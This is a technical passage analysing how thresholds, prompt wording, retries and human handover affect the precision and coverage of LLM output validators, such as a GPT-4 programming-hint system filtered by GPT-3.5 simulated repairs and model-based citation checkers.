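A developer who copies a published filter usually copies its settings too, and may have few labels for checking them. The hint system's rule has two constants. An explanation passes if at least 50% of the aided repairs succeed and the success rate does not fall, or if the rate rises by at least 25 percentage points. Phung and colleagues don't describe a calibration set for these values. They argue that the exact values matter little, because the results changed only slightly when they removed the constants from the rule.

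They tested three simpler rules. One drops the 0.25 clause, so a hint needs at least five aided successes out of ten and at least as many aided successes as unaided ones. Another drops both constants and keeps only the comparison with unaided repairs. The last drops that comparison and requires five aided successes. The table shows precision, with coverage in brackets:

| Rule | Algorithms | Regular expressions | Data analysis |
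|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 94.7% (76.0%) | 97.6% (87.5%) | 95.5% (73.3%) |
| Without the 0.25 clause | 94.1% (68.0%) | 97.6% (87.5%) | 95.5% (73.3%) |
| Without either constant | 95.2% (84.0%) | 97.6% (87.5%) | 92.3% (86.7%) |
| Without the comparison | 86.8% (76.0%) | 91.7% (100%) | 95.5% (73.3%) |

Removing the constants changed precision by at most about three percentage points. Coverage varied more, ranging from 68% to 84% on the algorithm exercises and rising by 13 points on the data analysis exercise when both constants were removed.

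### Where the constants can change a decision

With ten unaided runs and ten aided runs, there are 121 possible pairs of success counts (*n*₁, *n*₂). The full rule releases the hint for 54 of them. Dropping the 0.25 clause removes only (0, 3), (0, 4) and (1, 4). Dropping both constants instead adds 12 pairs, all with *n*₂ below five. So the constants matter only for programs that GPT-3.5 repairs less than half the time even with the explanation.

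Many values of the constants produce the same rule because the counts are whole numbers. Any improvement threshold above 0.2 and up to 0.3 requires at least three more successes, and any success threshold above 0.4 and up to 0.5 requires at least five successes. Raising the improvement threshold from 0.25 to 0.30 and lowering the success threshold from 0.50 to 0.45 would therefore not change any decision.

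On hard programs, though, removing the constants could have a large effect. Suppose an explanation raises the chance of a successful repair from 5% to 35%. If the runs are independent, the full rule releases the explanation 62% of the time, but the rule without the 0.25 clause releases it only 25% of the time. Dropping both constants would also let through far more useless explanations of hard programs, as the earlier calculations showed. The small changes in the table therefore depend on how many hard programs the datasets contained, and a course with harder exercises could give a different result.

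The tests also did not include raising either constant or dropping 0.50 while keeping 0.25, though these changes could matter more. Dropping only 0.50, the stricter alternative considered earlier, would exclude 18 of the 54 pairs.

### What 79 programs can show

On the algorithm exercises, the rules with 94.7%, 94.1% and 95.2% precision each released one bad hint. Their precision differs only because they released different numbers of good hints (18, 16 and 20, respectively).

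The exact 95% confidence intervals show how uncertain these figures are:

| Rule, algorithm exercises | Good hints | 95% interval for precision |
|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 18 of 19 | 74.0% to 99.9% |
| Without the 0.25 clause | 16 of 17 | 71.3% to 99.9% |
| Without either constant | 20 of 21 | 76.2% to 99.9% |
| Without the comparison, stricter rater | 16 of 19 | 60.4% to 96.6% |
| Without the comparison, more lenient rater | 17 of 19 | 66.9% to 98.7% |

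The first three results are each compatible with a true precision of either 80% or 99%. Even these intervals are too narrow for predicting performance on new exercises, because they were calculated as if the programs were a random sample, when all 79 came from seven exercises.

Across the three sets combined, the full rule released 62 hints, of which 59.5 were good (the half comes from averaging two raters). The rule without either constant released 68, of which 64.5 were good. Dropping the constants added five good hints and one bad one, which some developers would consider an improvement.

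The case for dropping the constants is weaker on the data analysis exercise. Without any filter, GPT-4 gave 28 good hints and two bad ones. With the rule without constants, the system gave only 24 good hints and still gave two bad ones.

A researcher would need about 1,050 released hints per rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in precision from 95% to 92% if the rules were tested on separate samples, and fewer if both were tested on the same programs. Either way, 79 programs are too few to show that the constants don't affect precision.

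### Is the comparison with unaided repairs worth keeping?

Dropping the comparison had the largest effect on precision. Over all 79 programs, bad hints rose from 2.5 to 5.5 while good hints stayed at 59.5, so precision fell from 96.0% to 91.5%. If these were separate samples with two bad hints out of 62 and six out of 65, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 27% of the time.

That test is too pessimistic, because both rules were applied to the same programs. The published comparison also changes two things, since the 0.25 clause uses the unaided successes too. A cleaner test starts with the rule that requires only five aided successes, then adds the comparison with unaided successes. This addition reduces the number of released hints from 65 to 60 and removes three bad hints and two good ones.

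If six of the 65 hints were bad, a filter that withheld five at random would catch three or more of the bad ones only 0.4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the comparison finds bad hints, but it rests on about three hints, none of them from the data analysis exercise. The calculation also assumes that the stricter rule withheld five hints that the looser one released. But the system tries again after a rejection, so the two rules may have released different hints for some of the same programs.

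There is also good reason to expect the comparison to help, because an absolute rule cannot detect explanations that make repairs less likely. The evidence for keeping the comparison is therefore stronger than the evidence for either constant.

### Settings that clearly matter

PyTaskSyn, the system that writes programming exercises, accepts an exercise only if a set share of its 20 simulated students solve it. Changing this share has a more obvious effect. Nguyen and colleagues tested shares of 0%, 50% and 100% and found a clear trade-off between precision and coverage. The results reported earlier used the default of 50%.

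At 0%, the students don't affect the decision, so the system works much like the version with only a simulated tutor, which accepted more exercises with unclear descriptions.

A requirement of 100% is very strict, as a calculation with independent students shows:

| Chance that each student succeeds | Passes at 0% | Passes at 50% | Passes at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 5% | almost never |
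| 80% | 100% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 95% | 100% | almost always | 36% |

With a 100% threshold, one careless mistake by any of the 20 students rejects a clear exercise, while a 50% threshold allows for occasional mistakes and still rejects most exercises that only a minority can solve.

The two studies do not show that PyTaskSyn is inherently more sensitive to its settings than the hint system, because Nguyen and colleagues changed their setting from no check to unanimity, while removing the hint system's constants affected only a few kinds of outcome. Moving PyTaskSyn's requirement from 45% to 55% might also have little effect if most exercises were either easy or impossible for nearly all the students.

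In the citation-checking experiments, the effect of the confidence threshold depended on the model. Kim and colleagues varied the threshold at which eight models flagged a reference as fake. For seven of them, the best threshold improved F1, which combines precision and recall in catching fakes, by less than 0.35 percentage points over the default. Those models' confidence scores took only a few distinct values, so most changes in the threshold did not change which references were flagged. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best threshold raised F1 by 8.2 points, but it also raised the share of genuine references wrongly flagged from 10% to 34%.

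The number of votes had a much larger effect. Kim and colleagues treated 12 models as a panel. The results below describe a system that releases references unless enough models flag them:

| Flags needed to withhold a reference | Genuine references released (*t*) | Fake references released (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 11.9% | 0.5% |
| 7 of 12 | 80.9% | 22.1% |
| 11 of 12 | 95.3% | 50.5% |

Changing the voting rule could turn the system from a filter that blocks almost everything into one that lets through half of the fakes. A developer who tested only the confidence threshold might miss this and conclude that the settings have little effect.

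### Rewording the prompt

The wording of a validator's prompt is also a setting, though developers rarely report it as one. Kim and colleagues tested four wordings on 150 references, 81 of them fake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "uncertain" for 2.0% of references with a shortened prompt, 4.7% with the default prompt, and 8.7% with one that encouraged abstention. The lowest and highest of these rates differ by ten references. For GPT-5.1, encouraging abstention raised the rate from zero to 19.3%.

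The verdicts changed too. This table shows how often the models accepted references as genuine, leaving out the undecided ones:

| Model and prompt | Genuine accepted (*t*) | Fake accepted (*f*) | *t*/*f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, default | 87.9% | 9.1% | 9.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, shortened | 92.6% | 24.1% | 3.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6, abstention encouraged | 98.5% | 33.3% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.1, default | 42.0% | 8.6% | 4.9 |
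| GPT-5.1, shortened | 78.8% | 28.0% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.1, abstention encouraged | 75.0% | 20.0% | 3.8 |

Encouraging abstention made both models less likely to call a reference fake, whether it was fake or not. This helps a system that acts on the flags, because the model wrongly flags fewer genuine references, but it harms a system that releases whatever the model calls genuine. With Sonnet 4.6, encouraging abstention would more than triple the share of fakes released among the references the model decided on.

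A single summary score can stay almost the same despite such changes. GPT-5.1's F1 was 0.759 with the default prompt and 0.755 with the shortened one, although *t* nearly doubled and *f* more than tripled. The ranking of the four models also changed little across the prompts, with an average rank correlation of 0.90. A comparison of models may therefore remain valid after a prompt changes, even when a threshold calibrated with the old prompt does not.

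Optimizing a prompt can make a filter worse if it optimizes the wrong measure. Kim and colleagues automatically optimized Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt for average accuracy on genuine and fake references. The average rose by 10 percentage points on the 200 references used to compare prompts, but by only 5.9 points on 831 new ones. On the new references, *t* rose from 53.2% to 77.6% and *f* from 12.9% to 25.4%, so *t*/*f* fell from 4.1 to 3.1. With the new prompt, the model would have had much higher coverage as a release filter but lower precision.

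Other tasks show similar effects. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items and compared their agreement across different wordings with their agreement when the wording stayed the same, to separate the effect of rewording from ordinary variation between runs. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and the drop on the task with an ordered rating scale was about three times as large as the next largest.

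Strong instructions to look for problems can make a validator reject valid work. In *Beyond Blind Compliance* (2026), models had to reason about text in images, and some tasks contained traps. A milder prompt, which asked for verification only if needed, made all five models tested refuse fewer valid tasks. GPT-4o and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B became somewhat worse at diagnosing the traps, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not.

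Phung and colleagues did not test different wordings of the hint system's validation prompts. Given how much wording affects other validators, changing or removing the instruction to reject bad explanations could matter more than changing 0.25 to 0.35.

### Why a result looks stable

Changing a filter's setting may leave the results the same because the setting has no effect, few outputs score near the threshold, or the sample is too small to reveal a change. Developers need different evidence to recognize each case.

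Plotting precision against coverage for every possible threshold shows whether the threshold affects the results across its whole range. The developer can compute this curve from the same stored votes, without calling the model again. For the hint system, this would mean trying every minimum number of successes from zero to ten and every minimum improvement. If long runs of consecutive settings gave identical results, those settings would amount to the same rule.

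Next, the developer should count the outputs near the threshold. For the string-merging program, no aided repair succeeded, so a small change to either constant could not have released the hint. The palindrome hint had six aided successes and two unaided ones. It would still pass if the rule required six successes, and its improvement of four would let it pass even if the rule required seven. A table of how many hints fell on each of the 121 pairs would let readers work out the effect of any similar rule on a single attempt. If most hints are far from the threshold, the choice of constants is safe for programs like these, though not necessarily for harder ones.

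Resampling shows how much a result depends on the particular programs tested. The developer draws programs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new sample is the same size. They apply both rules to this sample and record the difference in precision. After repeating this a few thousand times, they take the middle 95% of the differences as an interval. If the interval runs from a large loss to a large gain, they cannot conclude that the rules perform equally well.

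*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* used 2,000 such samples to test whether a model's check of its own answers ranked them better than its original confidence did. The paper measured ranking by the probability that a right answer would score higher than a wrong one. For Qwen-1.5B on questions about common misconceptions, the result depended on the wording of the prompt. With a prompt worded as an audit, the self-check was 0.9 percentage points better than the original confidence, with an interval from 4.6 points worse to 6.3 better. With the default wording, it was 6.3 points worse, with an interval from 12.0 to 0.8 points worse.

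These intervals overlap, but the wording may still make a difference. To test this, the researcher would have to resample the difference in results between the two prompts on the same questions.

Resampling works poorly when a sample contains very few errors. With one bad hint among 19, about 36% of the new samples would contain no bad hints, and none could include a kind of mistake missing from the original 19. An exact interval is better for estimating a single rule's precision, but telling whether two rules differ requires more labelled programs.

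## What happens after a rejection

When a filter rejects an output, the system can generate another and check it. It stops at the first output that passes, or after a set number of attempts, *k*. The hint system GPT4Hints-GPT3.5Val makes up to three attempts, and PyTaskSyn made up to ten.

To find out what the extra attempts add, Phung and colleagues compared the hint system with a version that tried only once:

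| Programs | Coverage, one attempt | Coverage, up to three | Coverage if attempts were independent | Precision, one attempt | Precision, up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 48.0% | 76.0% | 85.9% | 91.7% | 94.7% |
| Regular expressions | 58.3% | 87.5% | 92.8% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| Data analysis | 60.0% | 73.3% | 93.6% | 94.4% | 95.5% |

Retrying after a rejection raised coverage by 13 to 29 percentage points without lowering precision. With one attempt per program, the system released 44 hints, of which 41.5 were good. With up to three attempts, it released 62, of which 59.5 were good. The retries added 18 hints, all of them good, but with so small a sample, the true precision of hints released on a retry could be as low as about 85%.

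The column for independent attempts is calculated by assuming that every attempt at every program has the same chance of success as the average first attempt. The real system fell furthest short of these figures on the data analysis exercise, where 12 programs had no hint after the first attempt. Independent retries would have produced hints for about ten of them, but the system produced only four. Chance alone would almost never cause such a large shortfall, although it could explain the smaller ones on the other two sets.

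This is probably because the system rejects every hint for some programs. GPT-4 may misdiagnose the same bug each time, as it did with the string-merging program, or GPT-3.5 may be unable to repair the program even with a good explanation. A new attempt starts from scratch but uses the same student program, failed test and two models. GPT-4 also writes its hints at a temperature of zero, which makes it give nearly the same answer to the same prompt, so a new hint will differ much from the old one only if GPT-4 has based it on a different repair.

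If the new hint is almost the same as the old one, the retry only tests the same hint again, and the hint needs to pass by chance only once to be released. By the earlier calculation, a useless explanation of a program that GPT-3.5 repairs half the time has a 49% chance of passing the release rule on one attempt and an 87% chance of passing at least once in three. A developer can prevent this by comparing each new output with the rejected ones and keeping the old verdict if they match.

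### Why later releases can be worse

Suppose every attempt at a request produces a fresh output with the same good rate *g*, and the validator's error rates stay the same. Each attempt then passes with probability *s* = *gt* + (1 − *g*)*f*, and after *k* attempts:

chance of releasing an output = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

chance of releasing a good output = (*gt*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*)

Dividing the second formula by the first gives a precision of *gt*/*s*, whatever the value of *k*, so for a single request, an output that passes on the tenth attempt is as likely to be good as one that passes on the first.

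This no longer holds when easy and hard requests are mixed. Suppose a system gets 500 of each, and 90% of its outputs for easy requests are good, compared with 30% for hard ones. The validator accepts 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. It therefore accepts 83% of outputs for easy requests, and 97.6% of those are good. It accepts 41% of outputs for hard requests, and only 65.9% of those are good.

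| Attempt | Requests still waiting | Outputs released | Share released for hard requests | Precision of these releases | Total coverage | Overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 620 | 33% | 87.1% | 62.0% | 87.1% |
| 2 | 380 | 192 | 63% | 77.5% | 81.2% | 84.8% |
| 3 | 189 | 83 | 86% | 70.4% | 89.5% | 83.5% |
| No limit | | | | | 100% | 81.7% |

Most easy requests get an accepted output on the first attempt, so later attempts are mainly for hard ones. This lowers overall precision even though the validator is no worse than before.

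Retrying may still be worthwhile. Allowing three attempts instead of one releases 207 more good outputs and 68 more bad ones, which is a net benefit if the harm from a bad output is less than about three times the benefit from a good one.

Retrying without a limit is dangerous if the generator cannot answer some requests. All its outputs for those requests are bad, but if the check passes 20% of bad outputs (*f* = 20%), it takes five attempts on average for one to pass. The system therefore eventually releases a bad output for every such request.

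When *f* is low, a few retries add few errors. Iyengar shows that the errors an imperfect validator adds are at most *f* times the number of attempts. With *f* at 1%, three attempts can give at most 3% of requests a bad output. This may partly explain why precision held up in the hint study. GPT-4's good rate was also high without a filter, so there were few bad hints to let through.

### The limits of resampling

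Stroebl and colleagues studied the limits of retrying by generating at least 200 programs per task with most of their models and filtering them with the basic software tests described earlier. As the number of attempts grows, accuracy approaches a ceiling set by the share of passing programs that are correct. That share was lower for weaker models, and some of them could not match a single unfiltered answer from GPT-4o with any number of attempts, because GPT-4o was right more often than their passing programs were.

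The researchers then weighed the harm done by faulty programs against the benefit of correct ones. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when extra attempts cost nothing. When a faulty program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. They attribute this to most tasks being either easy or hard for a given model, as in the example above. With more attempts, the share of released programs that were faulty rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama models.

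A model of repeated attempts, using values observed for Llama-3.1-8B, divides tasks into easy and hard. The generator is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the faulty ones. An attempt at a hard task therefore releases a correct program 13% of the time and a faulty one 22% of the time. The best number of attempts is two if a faulty program does as much harm as a correct one does good, and one if it does twice as much harm.

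These models are old, and the tests never rejected a correct program, whereas model validators often do. A stronger generator or a validator with a lower *f* would raise the ceiling. But its cause does not depend on the age of the models, and newer evidence from mathematics is consistent with it.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had Qwen3-8B solve each problem up to eight times. An automatic check accepted a solution if its final answer matched the reference answer. Three people with doctorates in mathematics then checked 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups, without knowing which group a solution came from:

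| Attempts needed for an accepted solution | Accepted solutions that were wrong, by human judgement | By DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 28% | 11.8% |
| 3 or 4 | 35% | 18.4% |
| 5 to 8 | 49% | 24.4% |

Almost half of the solutions to the hardest problems reached the right answer by faulty reasoning or were wrong in some other way. The model judge's results showed the same trend, but it found only about half as many errors as people did, so a developer who used another model to measure the problem would underestimate it. The first group excluded problems that the model solved on both of its first two attempts. These were probably the easiest, so the overall rise may be steeper than the table shows.

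Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found that choosing among more solutions did not eliminate right answers reached through unsound reasoning. They had a scoring model pick the best of up to 256 solutions. Both the share with the right answer and the share with sound reasoning generally rose as the number of solutions increased, but the gap between them persisted. The gap was larger on harder problems. Counting a problem as solved if any of the solutions had the right answer exaggerated progress the most, because many of those solutions were unsound. The study did not include models trained to reason at length, which may make fewer such errors.

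Retries also gain less coverage than the average success rate suggests. Iyengar tested Llama-3-8B on 128 competition problems and found an average success rate of 27% per attempt. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them at least once. Ten attempts actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the general pattern. For any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks by the same factor with each new attempt. The average of this chance over many problems shrinks much more slowly, because it comes to depend on the few problems with very low success rates.

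### Using retries to afford a stricter check

If the model gets only one attempt at each request, the filter has to be lenient or many requests will go unanswered. With several attempts, the filter can reject more good outputs, because another good one may follow. For the patch-writing agent described earlier, Iyengar found it best to release the output unchecked when there was only one attempt, use a lenient threshold with two attempts, and use a stricter one with four or more.

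A strict filter with retries can achieve both higher coverage and higher precision than a lenient filter with one attempt. Suppose that, for the mixture of easy and hard requests, a stricter threshold lowers the share of good outputs accepted (*t*) from 90% to 60% and the share of bad outputs accepted (*f*) from 20% to 5%. With up to three attempts, the strict filter covers 71% of requests with 93.5% precision, making about two attempts per request. The lenient filter covers 62% with 87.1% precision in one attempt. This assumes that each attempt produces a new output. If the generator keeps repeating itself, the strict filter will mostly reject the same good outputs again.

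A developer may be able to predict whether retries will help without running them. Lu and colleagues tested every pairing of 12 models as solver and validator, letting the solver try each problem up to ten times until the validator accepted a solution. The gain in precision calculated from a single round of checking was a good predictor of the improvement from retrying, and a better one for ten attempts than for three. But if the validator accepted nothing, they kept the last solution, so their results describe accuracy at full coverage and do not show how many requests a filter would leave unanswered.

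### What a released output costs

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive an exact formula for the number of attempts needed when a system retries until an output passes an imperfect check. If every attempt passes with probability *s*, a released output takes 1/*s* attempts on average, each consisting of a generation and a check. In the example with the lenient filter, an easy request takes 1.2 attempts on average and a hard one takes 2.4. A request that the generator cannot answer takes an average of five and ends with a bad output.

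The hint system's attempts are expensive because each one takes 11 GPT-4 outputs (ten repairs, then the explanation and hint together) and 20 simulated repairs by GPT-3.5. The published coverage figures make it possible to estimate the total cost:

| System | Attempts per released hint | GPT-4 outputs per released hint | GPT-3.5 outputs per released hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 | 11 | 0 |
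| Filter, one attempt | 1.8 | 20 | 36 |
| Filter, up to three attempts | 2.1 to 2.4 | 23 to 26 | 42 to 48 |

The last row is a range because the paper does not report how many hints passed on the second attempt and how many on the third. Filtering with retries roughly doubled the number of GPT-4 outputs per hint. The 18 extra hints took the most attempts, at 2.9 to 3.9 each. The attempts run one after another, so students with difficult bugs wait longest for a hint. They are also the most likely not to get one.

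Stopping at the first accepted output costs less than generating a fixed number every time. In Iyengar's simulations of programming tasks, it cut spending by 5 to 25% with almost no loss of accuracy. Using the savings on tasks that were still unsolved raised the share solved by about half a percentage point.

A system that handles requests in batches can also move on from a hard request to an easier one. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) compared this strategy with working on each problem until it was solved. In one test, with a budget averaging one attempt per problem, the persistent strategy solved only a third of 1,319 school mathematics problems before the attempts ran out. Moving on solved more problems over a range of budgets, even with an imperfect validator. A tutoring system can move on in this way when it prepares exercises overnight, but it cannot easily postpone a hint that a student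 is waiting for.

### Passing the request to another model

A different generator may succeed where the first keeps failing, but models often fail on the same requests. In Iyengar's tests, the success rates of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on individual competition problems had a correlation of 0.80, and each model solved 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. Dividing the attempts between the two models solved 1.6 percentage points more problems, compared with the gain of about five points expected if their failures had been independent. Among coding agents, all 175 systems that had attempted a set of 500 software issues failed on the same 26.

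A clearly stronger model is a better choice than another of similar ability because it can raise the good rate for hard requests, while a similar model would just draw more outputs at a low good rate. In the earlier example, if a stronger model had a good rate of 70% on hard requests and the validator's error rates did not change, the precision of releases for those requests would rise from 66% to 91%. The gain would be smaller if *f* also rose, as it can with a stronger generator.

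Whether to use the stronger model from the start depends on its price. On the competition problems, one answer from Llama-3-70B cost about as much as eight from Llama-3-8B. Three attempts by the smaller model, which together cost less than one answer from the larger model, solved 36% of the problems.

### Handing over to a person

Phung and colleagues suggest that a human tutor could take over after the third rejection. In the hint study, 17 of the 79 programs would have gone to a tutor. If about 92% of the tutors' hints for those programs were good, the same rate as for their hints overall, roughly 95% of all students would get a good hint, compared with 89% if GPT-4's hints were not filtered.

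But the programs that reach the tutors are likely to be the hard ones. Without a filter, GPT-4 gave 70.5 good hints, 11 more than the filtered system, so the tutors would need to write good hints for at least 11 of the 17 programs, or about 65%, to make up the difference. If they wrote fewer, more students would get a good hint without the filter.

A classroom trial suggests that human help with hard requests is not automatically reliable. In the course where Phung and colleagues deployed GPT-4o's hints, students turned to an instructor for only 16 of the 146 hints they rated unhelpful. The researchers judged about half of the instructor's replies to be incorrect or insufficient. This figure is rough because it comes from 16 cases and one instructor.

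Human help was also slow, taking 13.5 hours on average to arrive, compared with about 20 seconds for GPT-4o's hints. Most of that delay came before the instructor saw the request. After opening one, the instructor took about 18 minutes to reply. Students kept working while they waited, and half the time they asked for more automated hints, but they solved only a quarter of the problems before the reply arrived.

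In that course, students decided when to ask a person for help. A filter could forward the request automatically after the last rejection, so that students would not have to read a bad hint and then choose to ask for help. It could also give the instructor the failed hints and the results of the simulated repairs. But the instructor would get more requests. If students had passed on all 146 unhelpful hints, the instructor would have needed about 43 hours to answer them at the same speed.

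### Who is left without an output

A filter withholds help unevenly even if it treats every output alike. In the mixture of easy and hard requests, 380 requests are left unanswered after one attempt, and 78% of them are hard. Retries reduce that number to 105 after three attempts, of which 98% are hard. People with hard requests who do get an output are also worse off, since a third of those outputs are bad.

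Filtering can also distort the released set in less obvious ways. In the grammar benchmarks described earlier, Tang and Qu took the sentence pairs for which most people supported the benchmark's answer and tested ten open models on those that a Gemini 3.8 Flash filter had rejected and those it had accepted. The models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on the rejected pairs. Removing everything the filter rejected raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random made no difference.

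In one French pair about a painter's materials, 92% of the human judges preferred the sentence with "matériaux" to the one with "médiums". All seven model validators rejected the pair, and only two of the ten open models agreed with the judges' preference. A validator that shares the tested models' preferences will tend to remove the items those models get wrong. The effect also appeared in Dutch, where the rejected pairs were 13.4 points harder, although filtering raised scores by only 1.6 points more than random removal did.

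Part of the effect arises because disputed items are hard for everyone. Pairs rejected by a single human judge were also harder for the models, by 13.7 points in English and French. Filtering hardly changed the models' ranking, so the filtered benchmark could still be used to compare them, but it overstated how well they all performed.

A developer who monitors a filtered system through the outputs it releases can miss the loss of coverage. Users can rate only what they receive, so their ratings don't reflect the good outputs that the filter withheld or the kinds of request it rarely answers. Tang and Qu recommend sending rejected items to human judges instead of deleting them. For a hint system, that would mean having people label a random sample of the withheld hints and recording coverage separately for each exercise and type of bug.
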